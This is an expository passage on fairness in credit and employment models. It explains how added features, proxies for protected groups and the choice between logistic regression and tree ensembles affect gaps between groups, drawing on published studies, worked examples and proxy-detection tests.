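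Bias can differ between groups when a straight line fits the pattern in one group but not in the other. Variance often differs when one group has fewer members in the training data. An extra feature may increase this variance by giving the trees another opportunity to split on noise.

When two models use the same features, their noise is identical and cancels out of the comparison. Adding a feature changes the noise and may also change the bias and variance. An analyst can roughly estimate the variance by repeating the comparison with training sets of different sizes. The part of the gap due to variance should shrink as the training set grows, while a gap due to noise will remain.

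Chen, Johansson and Sontag did this with a random forest that used census data, excluding gender, to predict who earned more than $50,000. When they increased the training set from 1,000 to 10,000 people, the gap in false negative rates between men and women fell by 40%. They estimated by extrapolation that unlimited data would still leave gaps of about 4 percentage points in false negative rates and 8 in false positive rates. They tuned the forest's settings only once, on the full dataset, so some of the improvement may reflect settings that suited larger samples.

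They also looked for people about whom the lender or any other user of a model might want more information. Among managers and executives, the forest wrongly predicted a low income for 41% of high-earning women and 16% of high-earning men. In all other occupations, the figures were 54% and 46%. They suggested that splitting the managerial category into narrower ones could reduce the gap, since the existing features may explain men's salaries in these jobs better than women's.

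*Unfair AI* (Haider, Clifton and Zhou, 2022) isolated the effect of unequally informative features. The study used 10,000 artificial college applicants in two equal-sized groups with the same share of qualified people. Test scores were informative only for the privileged group, and school grades only for the other. When the two features were equally informative, a simple probabilistic classifier had false positive rates of 4.2% and 3.7% for the two groups.

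They then made the grades noisier and trained several kinds of model, including a decision tree with at most five levels of splits. When half of the applicants were qualified, the tree wrongly accepted 8.6% of unqualified applicants in the privileged group and 30.5% in the other. In the training data, both groups had the same base rate and every label was correct. The gap arose because the available features described one group better than the other.

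### Choosing which feature to collect next

A lender can also look for features that would help the group its model currently serves worst. *Fairness for AUC via Feature Augmentation* (Fong, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes a method for this called fairAUC. AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen repayer above a randomly chosen non-repayer. It is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking.

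In each round, fairAUC calculates the AUC for both groups and identifies the lower one. It then estimates how much each candidate feature would raise that group's AUC. For a single feature with bell-shaped distributions, the formula is

AUC = Φ((μ₁ − μ₀) / √(σ₀² + σ₁²)),

where μ₁ and μ₀ are the feature's averages among repayers and non-repayers, σ₁² and σ₀² are its variances, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A feature is useful if the averages are far apart and the variances are small. The full method also accounts for how far the candidate overlaps with the existing score. The lender acquires the best candidate, retrains the model and repeats the process until the two AUCs are close enough. A data vendor can supply the necessary averages and variances before the lender pays for the full data.

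Fong and colleagues tested the method with a random forest on artificial data for 20,000 people. They measured disparity as the percentage by which the lower AUC falls short of the higher one. At the start it was 0.6%. The method first chose feature 18, which improved the AUC from 0.62 to 0.74 in one group but barely changed it in the other, so the disparity rose to 14.8%. Feature 47 then did the same for the other group, and the disparity fell to 0.7%. The disparity rose and fell because the two features were informative about different people. Proxies cannot explain the change, because the models were group-aware and did not have to infer the group.

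An analyst who tested only feature 18 would have judged it harmful. But in a logistic regression on the same data, the method acquired feature 47 first, and adding feature 18 then reduced the disparity from 12.7% to 4.4%.

Choosing the feature that produces the smallest disparity in each round works badly, because that feature is often useless for prediction. In the tests, this strategy kept the disparity small but predicted poorly for both groups. Fong and colleagues also offer a version of fairAUC that guarantees the disparity will not increase. It adds random noise to the new feature for the group that would otherwise move ahead, which means deliberately using worse data about some people because of their group. Neither version guarantees equal approval rates or error rates, because AUC measures only how well the model ranks people within each group.

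*An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) tested how adding features affects fairness in several types of model, including random forests and gradient boosting. The experiments started with one feature and added the others in the order they appeared in each dataset, leaving out the protected attribute. After each training run, they recalibrated the scores to match observed outcome rates. Total unfairness, the sum of two components, fell fairly steadily with more features, but the balance between the components shifted, and some changed sign. Adding features may therefore improve a broad measure of fairness while making a particular gap worse.

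### Weak features and scarce data

A feature can also do harm because the model gives it too much weight. Leino, Fredrikson and colleagues (2019) found in *Feature-Wise Bias Amplification* that linear models trained by gradient descent tend to give too much weight to weakly predictive features when there is too little data. If most of these features point towards the same outcome, their excess weight adds up and the model predicts that outcome too often.

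In one experiment with artificial data, the two outcomes were equally common. Each outcome had one strong feature, and another 1,000 weak features all pointed towards one of the two outcomes. With 100 cases in the dataset, the model predicted that outcome about 74% of the time. This overprediction shrank as the researchers added training data.

They also removed weak features from real datasets. On a prostate dataset with 5,966 features for only 102 people, the original model was right 53% of the time. Keeping only the most influential features raised its accuracy to 90% and reduced the overprediction of the more common outcome from 47 to 10 percentage points.

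The experiments measured how much models overpredicted an outcome, not a gap between groups. A gap could arise if the overweighted features were more common in one group. The experiments tested linear models and deep neural networks, so they do not show that random forests or boosted trees have the same problem.

More data does not always reduce this kind of distortion. *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification* (2022) trained image classifiers on between 10% and 100% of a standard dataset. Accuracy rose throughout, and beyond a certain size more data also reduced bias amplification. But amplification was also low with very small training sets, because those models had not learned the pattern that models trained on more data exaggerated.

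Standard training can also neglect a feature that matters only to a minority. *When majority rules, minority loses* (Bachoc, Boustany and colleagues, 2025) shows mathematically that a model may learn the majority's traits first and need a minimum amount of additional training to learn the minority's. Its experiments used deep learning, but a tree ensemble can neglect such a feature simply because its leaves have a minimum size. If the first lender required at least 60 people in every leaf, no leaf could consist of only the 50 people with rent records.

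### Comparing models with and without the feature

To measure how a feature changes the gap between groups, an analyst trains the same type of ensemble with and without the feature and compares the gaps. The same procedure works for the protected attribute. Shuffling the feature's values in the data given to a trained model is quicker, but it shows only how much that model relies on the feature. A model trained without the feature might use a substitute and make almost the same decisions.

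The analyst should use the same applicants for both models. New features often have missing values, and the analyst should keep the applicants who lack one and treat "no record" as a value. In the rent example, dropping them would leave only the 50 people in Group B who have a record, so there would be no gap to measure. The test applicants should also resemble the people the model will assess, since Lechner and colleagues prove that any rule that approves some people and refuses others has a large demographic parity gap in some population.

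The analyst should use the same training and test split for both models. Suppose the test set contains 500 creditworthy applicants from each group, and each model approves 80% of each group. The 95% margin of error on the gap in true positive rates is then about 5 points. If the analyst tests the models on different applicants, the margin on the change in the gap is about 7 points. If the analyst tests them on the same applicants, only those whose decision changes add to the uncertainty. If 4% of the creditworthy applicants in each group gain a loan and another 4% lose one, the margin on the change in the gap is about 3.5 points.

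This margin does not include the randomness of training. A random forest changes with its seed, the number that starts the software's random draws. A forest trained with one seed may use a complex proxy that a forest trained with another seed does not, so the analyst should repeat the comparison with several seeds and several divisions of the data. Speicher and colleagues averaged over 10 random divisions, and Chen, Johansson and Sontag over 50. These repetitions reuse data from many of the same people, so treating them as independent samples would make the result look more certain than it is.

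The analyst should also tune both models separately, choosing settings such as tree depth and minimum leaf size on data outside the test set. Reusing the old model's settings can hide the effect of a new feature. For example, with a minimum of 60 people per leaf, the first lender might conclude that the rent record makes no difference. If the analyst tunes only the new model, they may credit the feature with an improvement that better settings would have produced without it.

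### Choosing the threshold and reporting the gaps

The comparison also requires a rule for turning scores into decisions. The analyst can hold the threshold constant, for example by approving everyone with at least a 50% chance of repaying, or hold the approval rate constant by approving the same number of people each time. If both the threshold and the approval rate change, the effect of the feature is mixed with the effect of a change in lending policy.

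The choice between holding the threshold constant and holding the approval rate constant can determine the result. At a threshold of 50%, the rent record lets the first lender increase its loans from 50 to 100 and nearly closes the gap in true positive rates. If the lender has money for only 50 loans, it will give them all to the repayers in Group A, whose predicted chance of repaying is 100%, compared with 90% for people with rent records. The gap is then 100 points with or without the record. When measuring the feature's effect, a lender with a fixed budget should hold the approval rate constant, and one that lends to everyone below a certain risk should hold the threshold constant.

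Haider and colleagues found a similar effect among their artificial college applicants. With half of the applicants qualified and no limit on places, their probabilistic classifier accepted 49.9% of the privileged group and 49.4% of the other group. When they ranked the applicants and admitted only the top 10%, the rates were 17.3% and 2.7%. If the number of places or loans may change later, the analyst should test several approval rates.

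The report should give accuracy and both gaps, since each can suggest a different conclusion. For the first lender, adding the rent record reduces the demographic parity gap from 50 points to zero but raises the false positive gap from 0 to 10 points. The first change alone would suggest that the record has made the model perfectly fair, while the second alone would suggest that it has caused harm. The report should also give the underlying rates for each group, because a gap can close when the better-off group starts to do worse. It should state the gap's direction too, because a change from 9 points in favour of Group A to 9 points in favour of Group B looks like no change if only the size is given.

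Each gap and each change in a gap needs a confidence interval. One way to calculate the interval for a change is to draw a new sample of test applicants with replacement, apply both models to it, and record the difference between their gaps. After 1,000 repetitions, the middle 95% of the differences is the interval. Even a large dataset can leave considerable uncertainty. Chen, Johansson and Sontag used census data on more than 32,000 people and kept a fifth of them for testing. The false negative rate was 38.8% for men, with a margin of 2.6 points, and 44.8% for women, with a margin of 6.4. The gap is 6 points with a combined margin of about 7, so the data do not rule out equal rates.

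### Testing several features together

Testing features one at a time can completely miss their effect on the gap between groups. If several proxies are interchangeable, an analyst who removes only one at a time will conclude that all of them are harmless, because the model can use the remaining proxies instead. Removing them all at once shows their combined effect.

With a complex proxy like the one in the running example, whichever feature the analyst adds second appears to cause the whole gap. To avoid this, the analyst should train four models: one with neither feature, two with one feature each, and one with both. Comparing them lets the analyst attribute the gap to the two features together.

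This takes much more computation as the number of features grows. With 16 features there are 120 pairs and 560 sets of three, and each needs several training runs. Analysts can reduce the work by clustering strongly correlated features, such as postcode and distance to the nearest branch, and adding or removing each cluster as a whole. This works well for interchangeable proxies but can miss complex ones. For example, X₁ and X₂ are uncorrelated across all borrowers, so they would end up in different clusters. Their correlation is 0.8 within Group 1 and −0.8 within Group 0, so an analyst who calculates correlations separately for each protected group would notice the pair and test it together.

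## Choosing between a linear model and a tree ensemble

Tree ensembles usually predict default better than logistic regression, but they do not consistently widen or narrow the gap between groups. Researchers who compared the two on mortgages, consumer loans and job seekers' records reached different conclusions, partly because their data differed and partly because some comparisons changed more than the type of model, such as the number of people approved.

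### Winners and losers from a richer model

Fuster and colleagues start from a lemma about a lender who replaces a simple model with a richer one that uses the same features. Suppose the simple model is linear and each model makes the best predictions of its type, measured by average squared error. Then

new prediction = old prediction + u,

where u averages zero across all borrowers and is uncorrelated with the old predictions. If u had a positive average, the linear model could have reduced its error by raising all its predictions. If u were correlated with the old predictions, the linear model could have reduced its error by stretching or compressing them. The new predictions therefore have the same average as the old ones but are more spread out. Unless the two models agree about everyone, some borrowers now look riskier and others look safer.

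In the running example, the logistic model predicts 20% for every borrower. The tree predicts 28% for borrowers whose answers match and 12% for the rest, so u is +8 or −8 percentage points. Of the 1,000 borrowers to whom the tree assigns a higher risk, 900 belong to Group 1.

The lemma does not determine which group loses, or why. In the running example the cause is triangulation, because the answers matter only as a sign of group membership. If instead borrowers with matching answers defaulted at a rate of 28% in both groups, and those with differing answers at 12%, the tree would make the same predictions, and the same 900 members of Group 1 would look riskier. But the cause would be flexibility, because the answers would predict default in both groups.

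### What a random forest changed for US mortgages

Fuster and colleagues studied 9.37 million US mortgages granted between 2009 and 2013. Borrowers defaulted on 0.74% of them, where default means falling at least 90 days behind within three years. The features included income, credit score, loan size relative to home value, and state, but not race.

Researchers compared a random forest with a logistic regression that divided credit scores into 20-point bands and income into $25,000 bands and gave each band its own weight. On the 30% of loans held out for testing, the forest's R², the share of variation in default that it explained, was 14.3% higher than the regression's. The regression could already fit curved relationships between single features and default, so much of the forest's advantage probably came from interactions between features.

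In a VoxEU column, the four economists report that the forest rated about 65% of White non-Hispanic and Asian borrowers as less risky than the logistic model did, compared with about 50% of Black and Hispanic borrowers.

These percentages count every borrower whose predicted risk fell, however slightly. To estimate the practical effect, Fuster and colleagues simulated a competitive market in which a lender grants a mortgage if some interest rate would let it break even. Switching from the logistic model to the forest raised the acceptance rate from 77.7% to 79.3% for Black applicants and from 90.3% to 91.1% for White non-Hispanic applicants, so the gap narrowed from 12.6 to 11.8 percentage points.

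Interest rates moved the other way. Black borrowers paid an average of 0.02 percentage points above the market rate under the logistic model and 0.06 above it under the forest. White non-Hispanic borrowers went from 0.08 below the market rate to 0.09 below, so the gap between the two groups widened from about 0.11 to 0.15 points. Rates also varied more within each group under the forest, and the increase was larger among Black borrowers. A lender that looked only at approvals would conclude that the forest had slightly helped Black applicants, even though those with a mortgage would pay more on average.

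The simulation needs assumptions that the prediction results do not. Each mortgage in the data had one interest rate, which the lender had chosen with the borrower's risk in mind, so the researchers had to estimate how default would change at other rates. They also had no repayment data on rejected applicants.

### Separating flexibility from triangulation

To find out why the forest changed predictions unequally, Fuster and colleagues divided its improvement in accuracy into steps. They started with the group-blind logistic model and added race as a feature. They then allowed the effect of race to vary with the other features, and finally replaced the logistic model with a forest that also used race. If the blind forest was more accurate because it inferred race, a logistic model given race should achieve most of the same improvement. They also reversed the order, switching to the forest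 first and adding race last.

The table shows each step's share of the total improvement. AUC is the ranking measure described earlier, and precision is the share of predicted defaults that were actual defaults.

| Measure | Race first: adding race | Race first: adding race interactions | Race first: switching to forest | Forest first: switching to forest | Forest first: adding race |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
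| AUC | 6.28% | 2.04% | 91.69% | 89.77% | 10.23% |
| Precision | 9.05% | 22.43% | 68.52% | 94.14% | 5.86% |
| R² | 3.37% | 4.39% | 92.24% | 92.95% | 7.05% |

When race was added before the switch to the forest, the switch still produced about 92% of the improvement in AUC and R². The researchers therefore attributed most of the effect to flexibility. In the VoxEU column, they acknowledge that the order of the steps matters but say it does not change the overall conclusion.

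The running example shows how much the order can matter. The table below applies the same decomposition to the original version, in which only the group affects default, and to the version in which only the answers affect it.

| What affects default | Group first: adding group | Group first: switching to tree | Tree first: switching to tree | Tree first: adding group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group only | 100% | 0% | 64% | 36% |
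| Matching answers only | 64% | 36% | 100% | 0% |

If the analyst switches to the tree first, the tree gets 64% of the credit in the original version, even though all of its improvement comes from inferring the group. A high share for the forest in this order is therefore weak evidence against triangulation. If the analyst adds the group first, the group gets 64% of the credit even where it has no effect of its own, because it is a proxy for the answers. This order can overstate triangulation, so the small shares that Fuster and colleagues found for race when they added it first are much stronger evidence for flexibility.

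The evidence is weaker for precision. Race and its interactions account for 31% of the improvement in precision when they are added first, but race accounts for only 6% when it is added last. Precision depends on the borrowers with the highest predicted risk of default, who are also the most likely to be refused.

Fuster and colleagues also used the same features to predict which borrowers were Black or Hispanic. The R² was 0.062 for the logistic model with bands and 0.081 for the forest. If default rates differed by a constant amount between these borrowers and others with the same features, a blind model would pass on a share of that difference equal to this R², as in the running example. That share is about 6% for the logistic model and 8% for the forest. The forest is better at triangulation, but neither model can predict group membership well from these features.

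The result may not hold for other lenders, because the features identified a borrower's location only by state. A lender that also uses postcodes or shopping records gives its model much more information about race.

The decomposition also measures shares of the improvement in accuracy, which can differ greatly from shares of the change in a gap. The tree in the original running example lowers the mean squared error by only 4% but opens an 80-point gap in refusals. The accuracy measures average over all borrowers, most of whom were white, so they may barely reflect a change that matters a good deal to a minority.

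Whether a gap is acceptable remains a separate question even when the gap clearly results from the model's flexibility. The French banking and insurance supervisor, ACPR (2026), distinguishes a disparity from discrimination because discrimination involves a judgement about norms and context.

### Comparing models with and without the protected attribute

In *Reconsidering Fairness Through Unawareness From the Perspective of Model Multiplicity*, Höltgen and Oliver (2025) compared a linear model (logistic regression) with a tree ensemble (gradient boosting), training each with and without the protected attribute. They used US census data and records of 69,372 Swiss job seekers.

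Höltgen and Oliver used the Swiss data to approximate a controversial system designed by Austria's employment service. The system divides job seekers into three groups by their risk of long-term unemployment and offers expensive training only to the medium-risk group, so high-risk job seekers miss out. Höltgen and Oliver classed people as high-risk if their predicted chance of working for at least 6 of the next 24 months was below 25%. The table shows averages over ten random splits of the data, with gaps calculated before rounding.

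| Model | Gender as input | Men rated high risk | Women rated high risk | Gap in points | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Yes | 1.6% | 2.2% | 0.7 | 0.680 |
| Logistic regression | No | 1.7% | 2.0% | 0.2 | 0.680 |
| Gradient boosting | Yes | 3.9% | 8.3% | 4.4 | 0.700 |
| Gradient boosting | No | 4.5% | 6.1% | 1.6 | 0.697 |

Without gender as an input, boosting produced a gap eight times as large as logistic regression did. But it also put about 5% of all job seekers in the high-risk group, compared with about 2% for logistic regression. We would expect this from the lemma, because a model with more spread-out predictions puts more people beyond an extreme cut-off. Women were 1.36 times as likely as men to be in the high-risk group under blind boosting and 1.18 times as likely under blind logistic regression. Boosting was therefore still less equal in relative terms,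 but the difference between the models was much smaller than in percentage points. Isolating the effect of the model type would require cut-offs that put the same number of people in the high-risk group under both models.

Comparing the two boosted models avoids most of this problem, because they rated similar numbers of people as high risk. Leaving out gender reduced the gap from 4.4 to 1.6 points and the AUC by only 0.003. If the other features had revealed gender completely, the gap would not have shrunk, so the model without gender could infer it only partly, if at all. The remaining 1.6 points could come from that partial inference or from real differences in job prospects that the other features capture.

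In one of the census comparisons, logistic regression had the larger gap between the shares of men and women predicted to earn at least $50,000. The actual share was 15 percentage points higher for men than for women, and with sex as an input, the gap in the logistic model's predictions far exceeded that.

A smaller experiment, which used New York data with sex and education as the only features, makes the cause easier to see. The group-aware logistic model classified men as high earners if they had at least an associate's degree (usually two years of study) and women if they had at least a master's. It selected 47.7% of men and 21.2% of women, a gap of 26.5 points. A boosted model with the same inputs had a cutoff of a bachelor's degree for men and a master's for women, and its gap was 17.7 points. When Höltgen and Oliver removed sex, the cutoff in both types of model was a bachelor's degree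 for everyone. Both then selected 38.9% of men and 44.9% of women, because a larger share of the women had at least a bachelor's degree. The logistic model's accuracy fell only from 70.0% to 69.9%.

Höltgen and Oliver trace the large gap to the single weight that logistic regression gives to sex. This weight shifts everyone's log-odds by the same amount, but it changes probabilities more near a 50% cut-off than at the extremes. A shift of 0.75 raises a probability of 90% to 95%, but raises 50% to 68%. In the full census data the weight for women was −0.86, so a woman reached a predicted probability of 50% only if her other features would have given a man about 70%. A tree can instead apply a different correction for sex in each branch.

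The census results do not show that boosting is generally fairer either. Removing sex reduced the gap by about 80% for logistic regression when predicting income, and by about 80% for boosting on a second census task, predicting who was employed. Each was the largest reduction for any model on that task. The choice of model and whether to include the protected attribute have to be evaluated together, and a lender that may not use race or sex should compare only group-blind models.

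### Recent comparisons on credit data

*Advancing the Credit Ecosystem* (Zhao and Cochran, 2025), written for the US nonprofit FinRegLab and funded by JP Morgan Chase and Capital One, compares logistic regression with XGBoost. The study linked credit bureau records to bank account data for people who opened a new credit account in 2018 or early 2019, and predicted serious delinquency or default within a year. With bureau data alone, logistic regression had an AUC of 0.865 and XGBoost 0.883. Adding bank account data to the logistic model raised its AUC by only 0.003, so changing the model improved prediction more than adding the data did. The sample contained few people with little credit history, for whom the result might be different.

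At a cut-off of 3% predicted risk, XGBoost approved 67.7% of people and the logistic model 65.2%. XGBoost also approved fewer people who later defaulted. At looser cut-offs, typical of subprime lenders, the gap in approval rates shrank or reversed, but XGBoost still approved fewer defaulters.

Zhao and Cochran found that better prediction benefited every racial and ethnic group in the data, but the gap between groups may not have narrowed. For example, if a new model raises approvals from 70% to 74% in one group and from 50% to 51% in another, both groups benefit but the gap grows from 20 to 23 points. The credit bureau had inferred people's race and ethnicity, which adds some error to any comparison between groups.

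In *A Rank Graduation metric for Algorithmic fairness*, Atif and Giudici (2026) evaluated random forests and gradient boosting separately on 446,902 mortgage applications from New York in 2017, excluding race from the inputs. For each model, they compared the distributions of prediction errors in the two racial groups, using a statistic that grows as the distributions diverge.

| Model | AUC | Difference in error distributions |
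|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.679 | 78.6 |
| Random forest | 0.735 | 19.4 |
| Gradient boosting | 0.736 | 72.7 |

The forest had by far the smallest difference, while boosting's was close to logistic regression's. A statistical test still rejected equal error distributions for all three models.

The forest's advantage may come from its class weights, which have little to do with trees. Lenders had denied about 18% of the applications, and Atif and Giudici trained the forest, but not the logistic model, with balanced weights, so that denials and approvals counted equally in total. These weights raise the predicted probabilities of denial, which changes the size of the errors in both groups. Attributing the difference to the type of model would require training both models with the same weights or recalibrating the scores before comparing them.

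The outcome in this study was also the lender's decision, because the data did not record whether borrowers repaid. A model that predicts denials accurately may reproduce whatever bias the lenders had, so a smaller difference in errors does not mean the model assesses creditworthiness more fairly.

Studies disagree about whether machine learning makes lending less fair. Atif and Giudici describe a 2021 analysis of a large UK credit dataset by Bono and colleagues, who found that machine learning improved accuracy without systematically making outcomes less fair. *Algorithmic Fairness as a Risk-Management Problem in Banking and Insurance* (Alcarva, 2026) examined 20,000 applications to a digital lender in southern Europe and found that more complex models widened disparities. The disadvantaged group's rate of favourable decisions was 67% of the other group's under logistic regression and 58%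 under a neural network. A neural network learns differently from a tree ensemble, so the 58% figure cannot substitute for a result from boosted trees, although people often quote figures like it against machine learning in general.

A small gap between groups can also mean that a model has learned nothing. In *Measuring Fairness in Financial Transaction Machine Learning Models* (2025), logistic regression performed equally well for men and women but no better than random guessing. XGBoost was more accurate but had gaps between groups. Random guessing would also perform equally well for both groups, so this comparison is of little use in judging which type of model is fairer at a useful level of accuracy.

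Some gaps between groups will persist whichever model a lender chooses. *How Costly is Noise?* (2021) found that a widely used credit score predicted default less well for minority and low-income mortgage applicants, with an AUC 7% to 9% lower than for others. The study distinguishes modelling bias, which switching to trees may reduce, from data bias, which is in the credit records.

### What to compare before choosing

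Both models should have the same features and test data, and each should be tuned separately. Höltgen and Oliver used the standard settings for logistic regression but tuned the boosted model for accuracy, which may have exaggerated the difference between them. The logistic model should also be one that a competent analyst would use in practice, with bands for features such as income and credit score. Many lenders also build a separate scorecard for each customer segment, which, as Zhao and Cochran point out, gives the logistic model a simple form of interaction. If the trees are compared only with a plain logistic regression, they will be credited with improvements that a better scorecard could have made.

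The lender should then choose cut-offs so that both models approve the same share of applicants, and repeat the comparison at several approval rates. If Höltgen and Oliver had done this with the Swiss data, the difference between the gaps would have reflected which people each model rated as high risk, not how many. A lender with a fixed risk cut-off should also report the results at that cut-off. If the lender also sets interest rates by predicted risk, it should compare each group's average rate, because the mortgage simulation shows that approvals and prices can move in opposite directions.

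Varying tree depth can show which kind of flexibility produces a gap. Each step below lets the model represent more than the one before.

| Model | What it can represent |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression with one weight per feature | A straight-line effect of each feature on the log-odds |
| Logistic regression with bands, or boosted one-split trees | A curved effect of each feature |
| Boosted trees with two levels of splits | Interactions between two features |
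| Deeper boosted trees | Interactions among larger sets of features |

In the running example, the gap is zero for boosted one-split trees and can reach 80 points with two-level trees, so the cause must be an interaction between X₁ and X₂. Höltgen and Oliver's trees could have up to ten levels, so the larger gap in the Swiss data could have come from nonlinear effects of single features, interactions between pairs of features, or more complex interactions. A lender with many features can also use XGBoost's interaction constraints, which control which features may appear together on a branch. If preventing two features from interacting closes the gap and barely changes accuracy, the lender may be able to keep most of the ensemble's benefit without that interaction.

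To distinguish flexibility from triangulation, the lender needs to apply the within-group comparison of default rates described earlier to the applicants whom the ensemble rates as much riskier than the logistic model does. Tree depth alone is not enough, because flexibility and triangulation can need the same interaction. The comparison requires enough defaults in each group, which can be a problem when fewer than 1% of borrowers default.

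If the two models are almost equally accurate, the lender has little reason to accept the one with the larger gap. Höltgen and Oliver connect this to US disparate impact law, under which a rule that disadvantages a group can be hard to defend if an alternative would serve the same purpose with less harm. That alternative may be a linear model, a shallower ensemble, or an ensemble trained with a fairness constraint. But where the ensemble is clearly more accurate, keeping the linear model also harms creditworthy applicants it refuses and borrowers it approves for loans they cannot repay.

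## Testing whether features reveal group membership

Before training a model of the outcome, an analyst can test which features reveal a person's group. These tests need only the features and recorded group membership for at least a sample of people.

US lenders already run a version of this test. For *The Fair Lending Model*, Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and vendors who work on fair lending. Lenders typically ask whether each feature has an intuitive connection with creditworthiness, then check whether any are highly correlated with a protected attribute. Many sort their features into green, yellow and red lists and ban the red ones. Sharma notes from the same interviews that regulators have given lenders no concrete measure or cut-off for this.

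### Screening one feature at a time

Correlation measures only the straight-line trend, so it is zero in the earlier three-band example, where Group 1 made up 70%, 10% and 70% of the bands. AUC has the same weakness when calculated from a feature's raw values. This AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen group member has a higher value than a randomly chosen non-member, which is 0.5 in the same example.

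Mutual information measures how much knowing the feature reduces uncertainty about the group, on average:

I(X; A) = Σ P(x, a) log [P(x, a) / (P(x) P(a))],

where the sum covers every combination of feature value x and group a. It is zero only if the feature and the group are independent, so it does detect the three-band pattern.

Cramér's V, which ranges from 0 to 1, also detects it. The measure compares the number of people in each combination of feature value and group with the number expected if feature and group were unrelated. With two groups, V² is the share of the variance in group membership that the feature explains. In the three-band example, V is 0.57 and V² is 0.32. The tree in that example also passed on 32% of the difference between the groups' default rates.

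Another option is to guess each person's group from the feature and count the correct guesses. Guessing by band is right for 77% of borrowers, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

All of these measures average over everyone, so they can be low even when a rare feature value strongly indicates group membership. Suppose 20% of applicants belong to a group, and 1% of applicants have a feature value that raises this share to 83%. Applicants with this value are about four times as likely as the average applicant to belong to the group. Yet Cramér's V is only 0.16, the mutual information is less than 2% of the total uncertainty about the group, and the accuracy of the best guess rises only from 80% to 80.7%.

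Weerts and colleagues point out that a link between a feature and a group may also hold in only one direction. Where same-sex couples cannot marry, people who have only had same-sex relationships have never married, but neither have many straight people, so the overall association between marital status and sexual orientation is weak. They suggest looking at the full table of feature values against groups, which shows such patterns.

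A link between a feature and a protected group can matter in law even if it holds for only part of the group. Weerts and colleagues describe a British case in which a swimming pool gave free entry to people who had reached the state pension age, then 60 for women and 65 for men. Men aged 65 and over also swam free, but everyone aged 60 to 64 who had to pay was a man, and this was enough for direct discrimination.

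### Finding the most revealing region of a feature

Sharma's test, published in November 2026, looks for the region of a feature where the group's share is highest. A region can be a single value, such as a country, or a range of numbers. The feature counts as a proxy if the highest share is at least

T = Bπ / (1 − π + Bπ),

where π is the group's base rate and B is the strength of evidence the analyst requires. Setting B to 19 means that group members must be at least 19 times as likely as other people to fall in the region.

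If the base rate is 20%, the odds that a randomly chosen person belongs to the group are 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. Evidence of strength 19 multiplies these odds to 4.75, which is a share of 4.75/5.75 = 0.826. The formula gives the same threshold, 3.8/4.6 = 0.826.

The threshold depends on the base rate so that the test requires equally strong evidence for every group. A fixed threshold of 95% would require evidence of strength 19 for a group that makes up half the population, about 614 for one that makes up 3%, and only 4.75 for one that makes up 80%. Proxies for small minorities would therefore be the hardest to detect.

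Sharma tried the test on three features in 10,000 artificial records with a base rate of 20%. The first has a smooth relation to the group, whose share rises steadily with the feature. The second has a local cluster, where the group's share jumps in one tenth of the records, near the middle of the range. The third has a value that only 1% of people share. The table shows the average results when the most revealing region of each feature has a strength of 19.

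| Measure | Smooth relation | Local cluster | Rare value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest group share (Sharma) | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.74 |
| AUC | 0.91 | 0.52 | 0.51 |
| Correlation | 0.57 | 0.02 | 0.16 |
| Cramér's V | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.16 |
| Mutual information | 0.204 | 0.098 | 0.009 |

AUC and correlation are high for the smooth relation but barely detect the local cluster. Cramér's V is still 0.50 for the cluster, so an analyst who already uses it would probably notice the problem. Only Sharma's statistic is similar for all three features.

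At a strength of 19, all three averages are slightly below the threshold of 0.826, so the test would often pass a feature of exactly that strength. At a strength of 40, the averages are above the threshold, between 0.85 and 0.89.

The highest share also doesn't account for how many people are in the region. Suppose a group makes up 65% of one half of a feature's range and 35% of the other. The strongest evidence is only 0.65/0.35 = 1.9, but the feature provides evidence of this strength about everyone, and several such features together could reveal the group quite accurately. Cramér's V, at 0.30, is a better indicator of this kind of proxy. Because the two measures capture different things, it makes sense to calculate both.

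### What the test found in census data

Sharma applied the test with B = 19 to the 1994 census data that Weerts and colleagues had used. The table shows some of the values the test identified as proxies.

| Feature value | People | Group | Group's share | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Husband | 19,716 | Male | 100.0% | 97.5% |
| Wife | 2,331 | Female | 99.9% | 90.4% |
| Works in private household service | 242 | Female | 94.2% | 90.4% |
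| Born in Haiti | 75 | Black | 96.0% | 66.8% |
| Born in China | 122 | Asian or Pacific Islander | 97.5% | 37.9% |
| Born in India | 151 | Asian or Pacific Islander | 82.1% | 37.9% |
| Born in the Dominican Republic | 103 | Other race | 20.4% | 13.7% |

Mutual information ranks some of these values misleadingly. It is higher for being married and living with a spouse (0.101) than for being a wife (0.055), although 89% of the first group are men and almost everyone in the second is a woman. The married group scores higher because mutual information is an average over everyone in the data, and that group is much larger.

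Country of birth shows the same problem. Being born in the United States has higher mutual information with being Asian or a Pacific Islander than being born in China, India or Vietnam does. But only 1% of people born in the United States belong to this group, compared with 3.1% of everyone in the data. The mutual information is high because being born in the United States is common and slightly reduces the chance of membership.

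When a group is very small, a feature can be strong evidence of membership even though most people with that feature are not members. For example, about 20% of people born in the Dominican Republic are in the "Other race" group, compared with 0.8% of everyone in the data, so being born there is strong evidence of membership in relative terms. But about 80% of people born there are not in the group, so a model that treated them all alike would mostly affect people outside it.

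A statistical proxy may also fall short of the legal standard. Weerts and colleagues think a court is less likely to find country of birth inextricably linked to race than to find "husband" or "wife" inextricably linked to sex. The EU's Court of Justice has held that one cannot presume that all citizens of a country have the same ethnic origin.

### Bin size, chance findings and the strength of evidence

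For a numerical feature such as income, the analyst must choose the width of each region. Sharma divides the feature into ten bins with equal numbers of people. If a cluster is much smaller than its bin, the other people in the bin dilute it. Suppose a cluster contains 2% of all people, and 90% of them belong to the group, compared with 20% of everyone else in the same bin. The group's share of the whole bin is then 34%, far below 82.6%.

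A cluster can also straddle two bins. If the local cluster in Sharma's experiment were split evenly between two neighbouring bins, the share in each would be about 48%. Overlapping windows along the range avoid this but greatly increase the number of tests.

Small bins produce proxies by chance. If the analyst divides 10,000 people into 2,000 bins of five, a bin exceeds the threshold when all five people belong to the group. With a base rate of 20%, the chance of this in any one bin is 0.2⁵ = 0.00032. The chance of at least one such bin among the 2,000 is 47%, even if the feature is unrelated to the group. With bins of 100 people, this chance is practically zero.

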